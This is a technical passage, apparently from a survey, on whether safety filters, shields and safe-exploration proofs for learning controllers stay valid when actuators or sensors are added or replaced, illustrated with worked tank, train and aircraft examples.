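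Because of lag, switching the new actuator off when in doubt can also be unsafe. Suppose x = 0, with w = −0.5 balanced by u = 0.5. The system falls back on the old filter and commands w = 0, but w has a time constant of one second, so it decays as −0.5e^(−t). If the agent applies u = −x, which the old filter permits, x falls to −0.18 before it recovers. The neutral setting exists here, but the agent can't reach it immediately. The tank's three-second hold on its valves causes the same problem in discrete steps.

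### Inputs that act indirectly

Many inputs do not change h directly. The force on a car changes its speed, which then changes its distance to a wall. The relative degree is the number of times one must differentiate h before an input appears, and for the car it is 2. L_g h is therefore zero, so the condition above cannot constrain the force. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that the condition is insufficient for such systems.

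The standard remedy is to filter at the second derivative. Seiler and colleagues require

h″ ≥ −α²h − 2αh′,

and also that the run starts with h ≥ 0 and h′ ≥ −αh. The last requirement excludes states in which the car is still clear of the wall but approaching it too fast.

A new actuator can have a different relative degree from the old one, which makes the filter harder to redesign than it looks. Suppose a cart carries a probe on a small slider, and the probe must not touch a wall. The cart's motor changes the cart's speed, so it has relative degree 2, while the slider moves the probe directly and has relative degree 1. If h is the probe's distance from the wall, s the cart's speed away from the wall and w the slider's, then h′ = s + w. A designer who stops at the first derivative in which any input appears gets the rule s + w ≥ −h, which constrains only the slider. The learner may then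 drive the cart towards the wall at 5 metres a second. When the probe is 2 metres away, the rule requires w ≥ 3, which a slider with a top speed of 1 metre a second cannot meet.

The definition would expose this error only if U reflects the slider's real limits, because the supremum is then negative in such states. Xu and colleagues note that with unlimited inputs, any h that the input acts on directly in every state qualifies as a control barrier function. Leaving out the limits of a weak new actuator can therefore make an invalid filter look proven.

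Xiao and colleagues consider a wheeled robot that has to avoid an obstacle. The robot's driving force appears in the second derivative of its distance to the obstacle, and its steering input appears in the third. A filter built at the second derivative can only slow the robot down or speed it up. To use both inputs, they let the filter set how fast the force changes, so this rate and the steering both appear in the third derivative.

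Now suppose the robot originally had no steering, and its filter was built for driving in a straight line. When the robot passes alongside an obstacle, the filter's braking has the least effect on the distance between them, and using the new steering to turn towards the obstacle has the most. The old filter's calculation of h″ leaves out this turn.

Even a correct filter guarantees only that h stays at or above zero. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025) show in *When are safety filters safe?* that a filter can do this while other parts of the state grow without bound, which might not have happened without the filter. A new actuator often adds states, such as its extension or temperature, that a barrier function written earlier does not cover.

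### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

A reachability filter looks at the state instead of the command. Its designer starts with a function l(x) that measures the distance to a failure set, such as a collision, and is negative inside that set. The value function V(x) is the smallest distance that occurs over a whole run from x, if the control does its best to keep the distance large and the disturbance does its best to make it small:

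V(x) = inf over disturbances, sup over controls, of min over time of l(x(t)).

The disturbance can depend on current and past control inputs but not on future ones. The unsafe tube is the set of states with V(x) ≤ 0, from which a disturbance can force the system into failure even under the best control.

The simplest filter lets the learner give any command while V is positive. When the state reaches the boundary, V = 0, the filter instead applies the command that does most to raise V in the worst case. Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) call this the least restrictive filter in *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. They also develop smoother versions, because this one switches abruptly between the learner's command and the safe one.

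*Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) considers what happens when U changes. A larger U cannot lower V, because the control maximises over more options, so the old tube still contains every state that is now unsafe, though it may also contain some safe ones. The old tube therefore remains valid when an actuator is added, provided the actuator's neutral setting leaves the old motion unchanged. With a smaller U, the old tube can miss unsafe states.

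Suppose a vehicle on a straight track can accelerate or brake at up to 1 metre per second squared, and an obstacle lies ahead. At speed v it needs v²/2 metres to stop, so at 2 metres per second the boundary of the unsafe tube is 2 metres from the obstacle. A new thruster that pushes the vehicle forward at 10 metres per second squared makes it reach the boundary sooner. If the filter measures the state continuously and can shut the thruster off instantly, it can still stop the vehicle in time with the old brake. In this ideal case, the filter needs no information about the thruster's strength.

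Real filters act at intervals. Suppose the filter checks the vehicle every 0.1 seconds, and at one check the vehicle is moving at 2 metres a second and is slightly more than 2 metres from the obstacle, so the filter does not act. With the old motor at full power, the vehicle could be moving at 2.1 metres a second by the next check, when it would need 2.2 metres to stop and have only 1.8. The designer can prevent this by making the filter act at 2.41 metres instead of 2. With the thruster, the vehicle would be moving at 3 metres a second by the next check and would need 4.5 metres to stop. If it started 2.41 metres away, it would have 2.16 metres left and would hit the obstacle at more than 2 metres a second. The filter would have to act at 4.75 metres to prevent the collision.

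Borquez (2026) calculates such margins systematically in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*. The expanded boundary encloses every state from which the worst command in U, combined with the worst disturbance, could bring the system into the unsafe tube before the next check. A new actuator can shrink the unsafe tube, because that calculation assumes the control is trying to stay safe, but it can also enlarge the margin, because that calculation assumes the most dangerous command. The old margin may therefore be invalid even if the old tube is still valid.

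In simulations, a small robot car drove through an enclosure with four obstacles, under a controller that ignored them. With checks every 0.1 to 0.4 seconds, the ordinary filter kept only 5 to 11 of 100 runs free of collisions. The expanded boundary raised this to between 67 and 86. Borquez offers a proof that the expanded filter is safe, but acknowledges that the remaining failures rule out a full guarantee. The fallback command is also held constant between checks, although the value function that produces it assumes continuous control. These failures occurred with the correct U and an exact model of the car, so a stronger actuator would add to an existing problem.

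Instant checks are not enough if the thruster takes time to shut off. Suppose it keeps pushing for 0.1 seconds after the filter takes over with 2 metres left, while the old brake works against it. The vehicle reaches 2.9 metres a second and needs 4.2 metres to stop, but it has less than 1.8 metres left.

The thruster's weight also matters. Herbert and colleagues treat a heavier quadcopter as one with a smaller effective U, because the same motors move it less. In their example, the quadcopter's mass increases from 5 to 5.25, as it might when picking up a package. If the thruster made the track vehicle 5 per cent heavier, the old brake would need 2.1 metres to stop it from 2 metres a second. The old boundary at 2 metres would be too close even with the thruster off, and someone would have to recompute the unsafe tube.

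### Differential dynamic logic

Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for systems in which a program makes decisions at intervals and the physical state changes continuously in between. A model in this language can assign values, choose between branches, run a differential equation for a while and repeat these steps any number of times. It can also contain tests, which discard a run if a condition is false. KeYmaera X, an interactive theorem prover, checks proofs about these models. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) applies the logic and the prover to a controller from the Autoware self-driving software.

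Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, explain the method with a train that must stop before a point e on the track. In each control cycle, which lasts at most T seconds, the train either brakes at rate B or accelerates at rate A. Braking is always allowed. At position x and speed v, accelerating is allowed only if

x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B ≤ e.

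The second and third terms give the distance the train covers while accelerating for T seconds, and the last gives the distance it then needs to stop. The proof uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, stays true after every cycle and implies safety. Here the invariant is x + v²/2B ≤ e, which means the train can still stop in time if it brakes now. The guard on acceleration ensures that the invariant still holds one cycle later. The guard also serves as a shield, which replaces a learner's command to accelerate with braking whenever the guard is false.

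If a train is travelling at 10 metres a second, with T = 1 second and A and B both 1 metre per second squared, the guard requires 10 + 0.5 + 60.5 = 71 metres of clear track. Engineers now fit a booster that raises the acceleration to 3 but leave the shield unchanged. The shield therefore still allows the train to accelerate with 75 metres left. One second later, the train has covered 11.5 metres and is travelling at 13 metres a second. It needs 84.5 metres to stop but has 63.5, so it overruns the limit by 21 metres even though the shield applies full braking from then on. With A = 3, the guard would have required 10 + 1.5 + 84.5 = 96 metres and prevented the train from accelerating.

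Feng and colleagues' proof holds for any positive A, B and T, so it was still valid, and entering A = 3 would have repaired the shield. The theorem covers only runs that the model can produce, and a model with A = 1 cannot produce one in which the train accelerates at 3. T must also match the new hardware. If the control cycle slows to two seconds, the guard should require 94 metres even without the booster.

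Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2022), in *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic*, examine how assumptions about physical limits can mislead. Their model of a self-driving car includes the actuators' limits as tests and discards any run that violates them, so the proof covers only the runs that remain. If the assumptions are too narrow, a faulty controller can pass. In the extreme case, they exclude every run, and the safety claim holds only because no runs are left to violate it. The paper adds conditions linking the assumptions to the invariant, which stop a proof from succeeding for these reasons. These conditions can't detect whether an actuator in the field has become stronger than its stated limit.

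The train's shield still intervenes after the real system stops matching the model, unlike the tank's shield in its paradise state. It applies its guard again in the next cycle and brakes.

An extra brake has the opposite effect to a booster. If it raises B from 1 to 2, the correct guard requires only 40.75 metres, while the old one requires 71. With the old guard, the train slows down earlier than it has to but stays safe, even if the new brake bypasses the shield. The invariant's left side, x + v²/2B, changes at the rate v(1 + a/B), where a is the train's acceleration, so braking harder than B can only lower it. If the brake drags while the train accelerates, the train ends the cycle slower and less far along than the guard allowed for. However, a safety rule about keeping clear of a train behind would need a new analysis, because sudden braking could then be the danger.

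### Which inputs the filter controls

All three proofs still hold with a new actuator if the filter can hold it at a truly neutral setting. Once the agent uses the actuator, whether they hold depends mainly on whether every input that affects safety passes through the filter and is in its model, and much less on the mathematical method. Choi and colleagues describe a safety filter as the final layer before the machine. That description is no longer accurate if a new actuator is wired in behind the filter, even if the software has not changed.

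Sending the new actuator's input through the filter is not enough by itself. If the filter receives both inputs in x′ = u + w but checks only u ≥ −x, the state can still settle at −0.5, just as it would if w bypassed the filter. The filter should check u + w ≥ −x instead. Similarly, the train's booster may stop accelerating when the shield commands it to, but the command comes too late because the guard uses the wrong value of A.

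An input that another controller operates cannot pass through the agent's filter. The designer must therefore model it as a disturbance, with a limit on its strength, and check that the remaining inputs can overcome it. This is why the buffer in u ≥ 0.5 − x works when u can reach 0.5 but fails when it can reach only 0.3. The designer can leave an input out of both the filter and the model if it only ever pushes towards safety, as the extra brake does, but this requires a short separate proof that it never pushes the other way.

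## Does a guarantee survive a new or replaced sensor?

A sensor can supply the observations that the policy uses, the labels that the shield uses, or both. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, the observer function computes each label from the true state, so the proof assumes that the label is always right. In a real machine, the labels come from sensors, and changing a sensor can make that assumption false.

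### Sensors that only the policy reads

If engineers fit a sensor whose readings go only to the policy, the shield keeps its labels, its model and its list of permitted actions. The correctness proof covers any learner, including one with an extra input, so it still holds. The policy may need retraining, as with the corridor robot and its new camera. It may propose worse actions in the meantime, but the shield still blocks the unsafe ones.

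Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance*, describe a simulated spacecraft that inspects another spacecraft. One policy receives six numbers, the craft's position and velocity in three dimensions. A second policy receives those six and five more, which give the number of points already inspected, the angle of the Sun and the direction of the nearest uninspected area. The safety filter has six barrier functions that limit speed and distance. These depend only on position and velocity, so the five extra inputs don't affect the filter's safety argument.

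Some safety arguments include a policy, such as the cautious fallback of Wendl and colleagues. If the fallback starts to read the new sensor, it needs a new safety proof. The simplest way to avoid this is to leave the fallback on its old inputs.

### When several states fit the readings

The standard model for imperfect sensors is the partially observable MDP, or POMDP. It adds a set of observations to an MDP, together with the probability of each observation in each state. The agent receives the observation but not the state. From its past commands and readings it can work out the belief support, which is the set of all states it might be in. If this set is B, the agent gives command a and then receives reading z, the new set is

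B′ = {s′ : a can lead from some s in B to s′, and s′ can produce z}.

This update requires knowing which transitions and readings are possible, but not how likely they are.

A shield then needs a single command that is safe for every state in the set, and there may be none even when each state has a safe command of its own. For example, the water tank's valve might be closed and free to open, with readings that fit a level of either 1 litre or 97 litres. At 1 litre the agent must open the valve, because another second of demand could empty the tank. At 97 litres it must keep the valve closed, because three seconds of inflow could raise the level to 103.

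Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, prove that if an agent can stay safe starting from a belief support (the set of states it might be in), it can also stay safe starting from any subset of it. This holds because any state reachable from the subset is also reachable from the larger set.

The paper does not discuss new sensors, but the answer follows from its result. If a second sensor gives reading y, the update keeps only the states in B′ that can produce y. If the model of the new sensor is correct, the new set is a subset of the old one and still contains the true state. Every strategy that was safe before therefore remains safe, and the winning region may grow but cannot shrink. In the tank example, a float switch that shows only whether the tank is more than half full would distinguish 1 litre from 97 litres and make both states winnable.

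The old shield also stays correct if it ignores the new sensor and keeps reading the old signal. Its larger set of possible states still contains the true state, although the shield may now block some commands needlessly.

### Shielding with limited sensors in practice

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) tested shields based on belief supports in six simulated grid worlds. Depending on the world, the agent had to cross a maze of traps without knowing its exact position, travel without running out of fuel, collect rocks that might be dangerous, intercept a robot, or reach a goal without being caught by other robots (two of the worlds). The table shows how many of 5,000 episodes had a safety violation for one learning algorithm, averaged across the six worlds.

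| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

Carr and colleagues also gave the belief support to the learner as an extra input, much as an added sensor would. This input sped up learning, though less than the shield did, and it did not make the agent safe. It shows where the agent might be now, but not which commands would lead to danger later. In the maze, a shielded agent with only the basic observations did far better than an unshielded one that also received the belief support and the list of commands the shield would have allowed.

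The theorems behind these shields hold even if the model's transition probabilities are wrong. For a rule that only forbids bad states, they also hold if the model includes transitions that never happen. However, Carr and colleagues assume that the observation model is correct, so a shield that uses a new sensor needs a new observation model before the theorems apply.

### What to prove before the shield uses a new sensor

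The proof mainly has to show that the new sensor never rules out the true state, so the model must include every reading the sensor could give in each possible state. Suppose a new gauge is modelled as accurate to within 1 litre but reads 80 when the tank holds 95. The shield then removes 95 from its set of possible levels and lets the agent open the valve. The old shield, which ignores this gauge, would have kept the valve closed, so the incorrect reading has made the system less safe.

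The shield should also combine the new reading with the set it already has. If it starts over from a coarse new sensor, the new set may contain states that the old readings had ruled out, so the subset argument no longer applies.

The shield can keep using the old winning region. Because every subset of a winning set is also winning, the shield can permit a command if every set it might lead to lies inside a set already known to be winning. Recomputing the region isn't necessary for safety, but it may reveal more safe commands.

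If two sensors contradict each other, no state fits both readings and the belief support is empty. Under a literal reading of the subset result, the empty set counts as winning because it is a subset of every set. The shield would then permit every action, as in the paradise state. The software has to treat an empty set as a fault and, for example, stop the learner. Engineers can test the new sensor's error while the plant runs, as long as the shield reads only the old signal until they finish.

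### A less accurate gauge

Replacing a sensor is riskier than adding one because the old signal disappears. The tank's limit of 93 litres for opening the valve refers to the true level. If the gauge can be wrong by e litres in either direction, a reading of r means that the level could be as high as r + e. A shield that relies on the current reading alone can therefore permit opening only when

r + e ≤ 93.

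With an error of up to 3 litres, the limit on the reading is 90, and the minimum for closing the valve rises from 4 litres to 7. With an error of up to 1 litre, the limit is 92 and the minimum is 5.

Now suppose engineers set the limit at 92 for a gauge whose true error is 5 litres. When the gauge reads 92, the tank may contain 97 litres, and three seconds of inflow would bring the total to 103, 3 litres more than the tank holds. The shield would allow this overflow even while following its rule correctly, because the rule contains the wrong value of e.

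Past readings can recover some of the lost range. Suppose a gauge with an error of up to 3 litres reads 86, then reads 91 one second later, and the valve stays closed throughout. The first reading means the level was at most 89, and it cannot have risen since. The second means it is at least 88. The level is therefore between 88 and 89, and the agent can open the valve even though the reading is above 90.

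If engineers wrongly believed the gauge was accurate to within 1 litre, the same two readings would reveal the mistake. The first would mean the level was at most 87 litres and the second that it was at least 90, so no level would fit both. But this check can miss a constant error. A gauge that always reads 5 litres too low still shows changes in the level correctly, so its readings can match the flow model until the tank overflows.

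Safe-exploration proofs have a similar problem. In the earlier Mars rover example, a safety value of 5 with a threshold of 3 certified everything within 2 metres. If a replacement sensor can be wrong by 1, the true value may be 4, which certifies only what is within 1 metre. Measurements from the old sensor keep their old margin of error, so the rover can still use them if the terrain hasn't changed.

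A replacement sensor can also fail to measure the dangerous quantity at all. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate, with a learned safety filter meant to lift the pan before the wax overheated. They trained one filter with a colour camera and another with the same camera plus an infrared one. Over 20 trials, the colour-only filter failed 85 per cent of the time, and the filter with both cameras never failed. The experiment shows how much safety can depend on a single sensor, but not what happens when someone adds or removes a camera and keeps the same filter, because each filter was trained for its own set of sensors.

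Ordinary accuracy scores can hide such a gap. A simple classifier identified overheating correctly in 87 per cent of cases from the colour image and 97 per cent from the infrared one. But when Kim and colleagues estimated how much of the uncertainty about safety each image removed, the figures were 22 per cent for colour and 80 per cent for infrared.

In their second task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The colour camera could detect a spill but could not show beforehand whether the bottle was full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model rated a spill as unlikely for more than half of the movements that caused one. With a touch sensor on the robot's finger, this happened only once. A shield has to act before a violation, so it needs more than a sensor that detects violations after they happen.

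### Shields over learned perception

Many robots use a neural network to estimate their state from camera images. The network's error rarely has a fixed maximum, as the gauge's does, so designers measure how often the network is wrong on labelled images, a step called calibration.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction, so the network outputs a set of possible states instead of a single guess. The designer uses the calibration images to make the sets large enough to contain the true state at a chosen rate, such as 99 per cent. The shield then permits a command only if it would be safe in every state in the set.

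They tested this on a simulated aircraft that follows the centre line of a taxiway. The shield generally made failures less likely than one that used only the network's single guess. But at high coverage rates, the sets were often so large that no command was safe for every state in them, and the aircraft got stuck.

The coverage rate holds only for new images from the same distribution as the calibration images, and changing the policy can change the distribution of new images. Suppose 95 per cent of the calibration images come from the middle of the taxiway, where the set always contains the true state, and 5 per cent come from the edge, where the set contains it 80 per cent of the time. The overall rate is then 99 per cent. If the aircraft later spends half its time near the edge, the rate falls to 90 per cent, even with the same camera and network. For this reason, Scarbro and colleagues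 leave a guarantee for the complete system to future work.

This is an exception to the rule that a new sensor is harmless if only the policy uses it. The sensor may lead the policy to visit different states, which can invalidate the shield's coverage rate even though the shield has not changed.

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, avoid this problem by measuring the network's errors separately for each true state. For each state s and output o, they calculate a confidence interval for the probability that the network outputs o in s. These probabilities do not depend on how often the agent visits s. The shield tracks every belief (a probability for each state) that fits the intervals and the history, and permits a command only if it is safe with probability at least β under every such belief.

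If a command that is safe in the current state keeps the system in the safe set with probability at least γ at each step, the probability of staying there for H steps is at least

(βγ)ᴴ.

This guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence in the calibration data. In the taxiing test, with β = 0.95, γ = 1 and H = 20, the guaranteed probability is only about 36 per cent, although 66 to 73 per cent of simulated runs at this setting avoided failure. A shield of the kind Carr and colleagues use had no winning belief support in this test and blocked at least about 91 per cent of runs. With learned perception, the choice is therefore between a weak guarantee and a shield that is often too strict to use.

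### Why a new camera needs new calibration data

Scarbro and Mangal distinguish between a change in the states the agent visits and a change in the error rates within each state. They do not discuss replacing hardware, but a new camera can change the error rates, because the same scene can produce a different image and a different output. Their intervals account for the limited number of calibration images from the old camera, but those images contain no information about a new one.

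Suppose an aircraft is equally likely to be in the centre or at the edge, and the network reports "centre" in 99 per cent of images taken in the centre. With the old camera, it also reports "centre" in 1 per cent of images taken at the edge, so after a report of "centre" the probability that the aircraft is at the edge is 1 per cent. If a new camera raises the error rate at the edge to 20 per cent, that probability becomes 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.99), or about 17 per cent. A shield with β = 0.95 that still uses the old figures would permit commands that are safe only in the centre, although the probability that they are safe is now about 83 per cent.

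New calibration can require a lot of data. If the network never makes a particular error in n images of a state, the upper end of the confidence interval for that error is

1 − (α/2)^(1/n),

where α is the accepted chance that this interval is wrong. The taxiing model has 16 states and 16 outputs, which makes 256 intervals. Dividing a total chance of 5 per cent equally among them gives α ≈ 0.0002. Bounding an error rate at 1 per cent would then take about 920 images of that state without a single such error. Conformal prediction can need less data because it does not bound each error separately, but those data must also come from the new camera.

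### Sensors that change the system

The subset argument assumes that the new sensor only provides information. If installing or using it changes how the system moves, the agent may reach states that the old model excludes. A heavy camera on a quadcopter has the same effect as the package in the earlier example, so someone has to recompute the unsafe tube even if the filter never reads the camera.

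A replacement sensor may also report late. With an exact and immediate gauge, the shield can keep the valve open for another second at 97 litres, because at most 2 more litres will arrive. If the gauge is one second late, a reading of 97 may mean the tank already holds 99 litres, and another second could bring it to 101. The limit for staying open therefore drops to 95. The limit for opening stays at 93, because the valve has been closed for at least three seconds, so the level cannot have risen since the reading.

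Processing the readings also takes time. In tests on spacecraft processors, Dunlap and colleagues found that a policy and the fastest type of filter together took less than 20 milliseconds. By contrast, Scarbro and Mangal recommend their most cautious shield only for small models or slow control loops.

Some sensors change the system they measure. A water-quality sensor that draws half a litre from the tank every second has the same effect as the drain when someone else controls it. In the worst case, the tank loses water even with the inlet open, so no level is safe, however accurate the sensor is.

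The problem disappears if the sensor draws water only when the agent chooses to take a sample. Sampling is then a new action with a neutral setting, so the old shield stays correct as long as it blocks sampling by default. In one of the grid worlds of Carr and colleagues, the agent can also choose to scan the whole grid to locate a faster robot, but it cannot move during that step. The shield has to check a scan like any other command, because standing still may let the robot catch the agent.

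## Do safe-exploration proofs based on data extend to new actions?

The new limits for the tank's valves and the train's booster came from the known strength of the hardware. Often nobody knows an action's effects that well, so the agent has to learn them from data. The resulting proofs hold with high probability, and only for actions covered by the data or some further assumption. A new action starts with no data. If its actuator has a neutral setting, the old proof usually still holds as long as the agent leaves the actuator there. Extending the proof to the new action is much harder, because the agent has to try the action to gather the data.

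### Shields built from data

A probabilistic shield requires the probability of each transition, which an agent can estimate by counting outcomes. If an action causes 20 accidents in 1,000 trials, the estimated risk is 2 per cent. A 95 per cent confidence interval accounts for chance variation by giving a range, here about 1.2 to 3.1 per cent. A robust MDP uses such ranges instead of exact probabilities.

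Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, treat a robust MDP as a game. The agent picks an action, and an adversary picks the worst probabilities P that the ranges allow. The shield relies on a function β(s), an upper bound on the probability of a violation from state s if the agent acts as safely as possible. The bound is valid if β is 1 in every state that breaks the rule and, in every other state,

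min over a of [max over P of Σ P(s′) · β(s′)] ≤ β(s).

Each run starts with a budget for the probability of a violation, for example 5 per cent. The agent assigns a share of risk to each possible next state. No state may receive less than its β, and the worst-case average may not exceed the remaining budget. This keeps the probability of a violation over the whole run within 5 per cent, whereas a limit on each step would let risks accumulate. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield allows is safe if the true probabilities lie within the ranges. Under further conditions, the shield also allows policies that earn nearly as much reward as any safe policy.

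Tests of the shield used three simulated environments, one based on Pac-Man, with 10 to 20,000 samples of each action in each state. The shield met the required safety level wherever it could be built. A shield based on single estimates rather than ranges often missed that level when data were scarce. In one Pac-Man variant, the smallest samples gave ranges so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. Each safety figure came from 15 evaluation episodes, averaged over three training runs, so the tests could have missed small shortfalls.

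### An action that nobody has tried

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues keep the action set fixed, but the effect of a new action follows from their definitions. The old β stays valid, because adding an action cannot raise a minimum taken over actions. For the new action, their interval formula gives every transition a probability range from 0 to 1. If an accident is a possible outcome, the worst case is therefore an accident with probability 1.

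The shield still lets the agent take an untried action with small probability, because it limits the average risk over the agent's random choices. If the budget is 5 per cent and an old action carries no risk, the agent may take the untried action with probability 5 per cent, and the guarantee for the run holds even if that action always ends in disaster. Once the agent takes it, the shield may permit anything for the rest of the run, since the calculation already counts that run as a violation.

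Knowing which states a new action can lead to gives an upper bound on its risk, even without data. If it can lead only to states whose β is 0, 1 or 3 per cent, its risk is at most 3 per cent, whatever the probabilities are. An engineer may know which states are possible from the actuator's design. Samples alone can't establish this, because a transition that never occurred in the data may still be possible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues handle this problem by assuming that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability.

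*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the designer knows all possible transitions but not their probabilities. The agent collects data as it learns, and the program uses the data to estimate a range for each action's risk and recompute the shield, by default every 1,000 episodes. If an action's risk lies between 10 and 30 per cent and the limit is 20, a pessimistic shield blocks the action and an optimistic one permits it. For an untried action that might cause an accident, the range is close to 0 to 100 per cent, so the pessimistic shield normally blocks it and the optimistic shield permits it without proof that it is safe.

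The pessimistic shield also treats a new action differently depending on when it arrives. At the start of training, every action looks unsafe, so the shield falls back to allowing any action that looks about as safe as the safest-looking one, which may be all of them. If the same action arrives later, the shield blocks it because the old actions already have data and look safer.

In the experiments, when the shield also restricted random exploration, agents eventually stopped trying new actions once the shield had found one acceptable route, and in two of the five environments this made them miss better routes. The standard version therefore does not apply the shield during random exploration, which takes up 5 per cent of steps. With five actions, one of them new, the agent would try the new one at random, without any safety guarantee, in 1 per cent of steps, or at least once in 63 per cent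 of 100-step episodes.

In an environment where the agent had to avoid falling into a gravity well, the final policy was unsafe in 99 per cent of episodes without a shield and in about 4 per cent with an adaptive shield. These figures exclude accidents during training. They also come from an estimator that has no guarantee for a finite amount of data. An estimator with such a guarantee needed more data and sometimes never became precise enough.

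### The error budget

The guaranteed estimator uses Hoeffding's inequality. After n trials, the true probability lies within

η = √(ln(2/δ₁) / 2n)

of the observed frequency, except with probability at most δ₁. The shield's guarantee needs all its intervals to be correct at once, so the designer divides the total permitted error among them.

Suppose a model has 100 states and 4 actions, with 1,000 trials of each action in each state and a total permitted error of 0.05. If the designer needs one interval per state and action, for the chance of an immediate accident, there are 400 intervals, each with a permitted error of 0.000125 and an η of about 0.0696. A fifth action adds 100 intervals, which lowers the permitted error per interval to 0.0001 and raises η for the old intervals only to 0.0704. The adaptive shield needs a separate interval for every possible next state. With 100 possible next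 states for each state and action, η would rise from 0.0845 to 0.0852.

Adding an action therefore barely widens the old intervals. The new action has no data, however, and equally narrow intervals for it would take 1,000 trials in each of 100 states, or 100,000 in all. Showing only that its risk in a given state is below 5 per cent takes 1,981 trials without an accident under Hoeffding's inequality, or 194 under the Clopper-Pearson formula, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use. But an action with a true risk of 1 per cent would cause about two accidents on average in 194 trials. Testing in a simulator avoids real accidents, but the proof then depends on whether the simulator models the new actuator correctly.

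The designer may also have no error budget left. In the example, the old shield has already relied on intervals with a combined error of 0.05. Widening them restores the guarantee for the period after the change. A guarantee for all of training must still include the error of the original intervals, so 100 new ones with an error of 0.0001 each raise the total to 0.06.

A designer who expects new hardware can reserve part of the budget. Reserving 0.01 leaves 0.0001 for each of the 400 original intervals, so η is again 0.0704. Each later action can then use half of the remaining reserve, so the reserve never runs out.

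Hoeffding's inequality also assumes a number of trials fixed in advance. Engineers who check the data after every batch and admit the new action as soon as it passes give it several chances to pass by luck. They therefore need to divide the allowed error probability among the checks.

### Proofs that assume smoothness

Methods that count trials treat every action separately, so 1,000 trials of a valve at half power can't be used to predict what it does at 60 per cent. Gaussian-process methods use data on one action to predict the effects of similar ones. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives a prediction and a margin of error for every state and action, with wider margins further from the data. A function called the kernel sets how quickly similarity decreases with distance.

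The ActSafe algorithm (As, Sukhija and colleagues, *ACTSAFE*, 2024) relies on such a model. Its proof assumes that the system's response and the safety cost change smoothly, that random noise is Gaussian, and that the unknown response fits the chosen kernel and has limited complexity. It also needs at least one policy that already keeps an episode's expected cost within the limit d.

The algorithm keeps every model of the system that is still plausible given the data. If a policy in the safe set has a worst-case expected cost under these models that is below the limit d, the algorithm adds policies that are close enough to it. It then runs the safe policy with the most uncertain outcome. The new data reduce the uncertainty, so the algorithm can add more policies. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within d in every episode.

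As and colleagues also bound the number of episodes n needed to find a policy whose reward is within ε of the best that the expanding safe set can reach:

n / (γ · b⁴) ≥ C · (H + 1) · T⁶ / ε².

Here γ is the most information that n episodes could yield, b sets the width of the confidence margins, H is the number of expansions, T is the number of steps per episode, and C combines the constants. Doubling the episode length multiplies the right-hand side by 64.

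In tests on a simulated pendulum and a pole on a cart, ActSafe explored for ten episodes without any safety cost. A version that ignored the margins of error broke the limits. For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with neural networks and let the agent collect data for 200,000 steps with no safety requirement. A new actuator would need a similar warm-up while its effects are least known.

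The analysis by As and colleagues does not address new actuators, but its assumptions indicate what would change. A new actuator adds a coordinate w to every action. If w = 0 is a neutral setting, the known safe policy and the old data remain valid at w = 0.

The kernel, however, now needs an assumption about how quickly the system's response changes with w. Old data cannot test this assumption, because w was 0 in every sample. In a common type of kernel, the similarity between settings 0 and w is exp(−w²/2ℓ²), where ℓ is called the length scale. Even if old data have removed all uncertainty at w = 0, the share of the original uncertainty that remains at w is

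√(1 − exp(−w²/ℓ²)).

With a length scale of ℓ = 1, this share is 10 per cent at w = 0.1 and 80 per cent at w = 1. If the correct length scale is 0.2, the share at w = 0.1 is 47 per cent, so the margin computed with ℓ = 1 would be almost five times too narrow there.

The theorem's test for admitting policies also makes the first steps very small. Suppose an episode has 10 steps, the cost is at most 1 per step, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and both smoothness constants are 1. Holding the new actuator at w throughout the episode then counts as a possible extra cost of 1,010w. If the known policy has a slack of 1, the first permitted setting is about 0.001. The practical version of ActSafe instead checks each policy directly against the plausible models, which can allow larger steps but relies more heavily on the untested length scale.

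### How many more samples a new input needs

Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, give a bound in which the number of control parameters appears explicitly. Let n be the number of state variables, m the number of parameters that describe a control, and ν a measure of smoothness (roughly, how many derivatives the system's probability density has). Their theorem requires

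ν > ½ · max(n, m + 1),

and the number of iterations needed to reduce uncertainty below η grows roughly as

η^−(2 + (m + 1)/ν).

For a system with two state variables and two control parameters, adding a third control parameter raises the required smoothness ν from above 1.5 to above 2, so the theorem would cover a system with ν = 1.8 before the change but not after. With ν = 4, the theorem still applies, but the exponent rises from 2.75 to 3. At η = 0.1, ignoring constants, this requires about 1.8 times as many iterations. Each iteration also needs more runs, so the total number of runs grows by a factor of about 4.6. A single actuator can add several parameters if its setting changes during a run.

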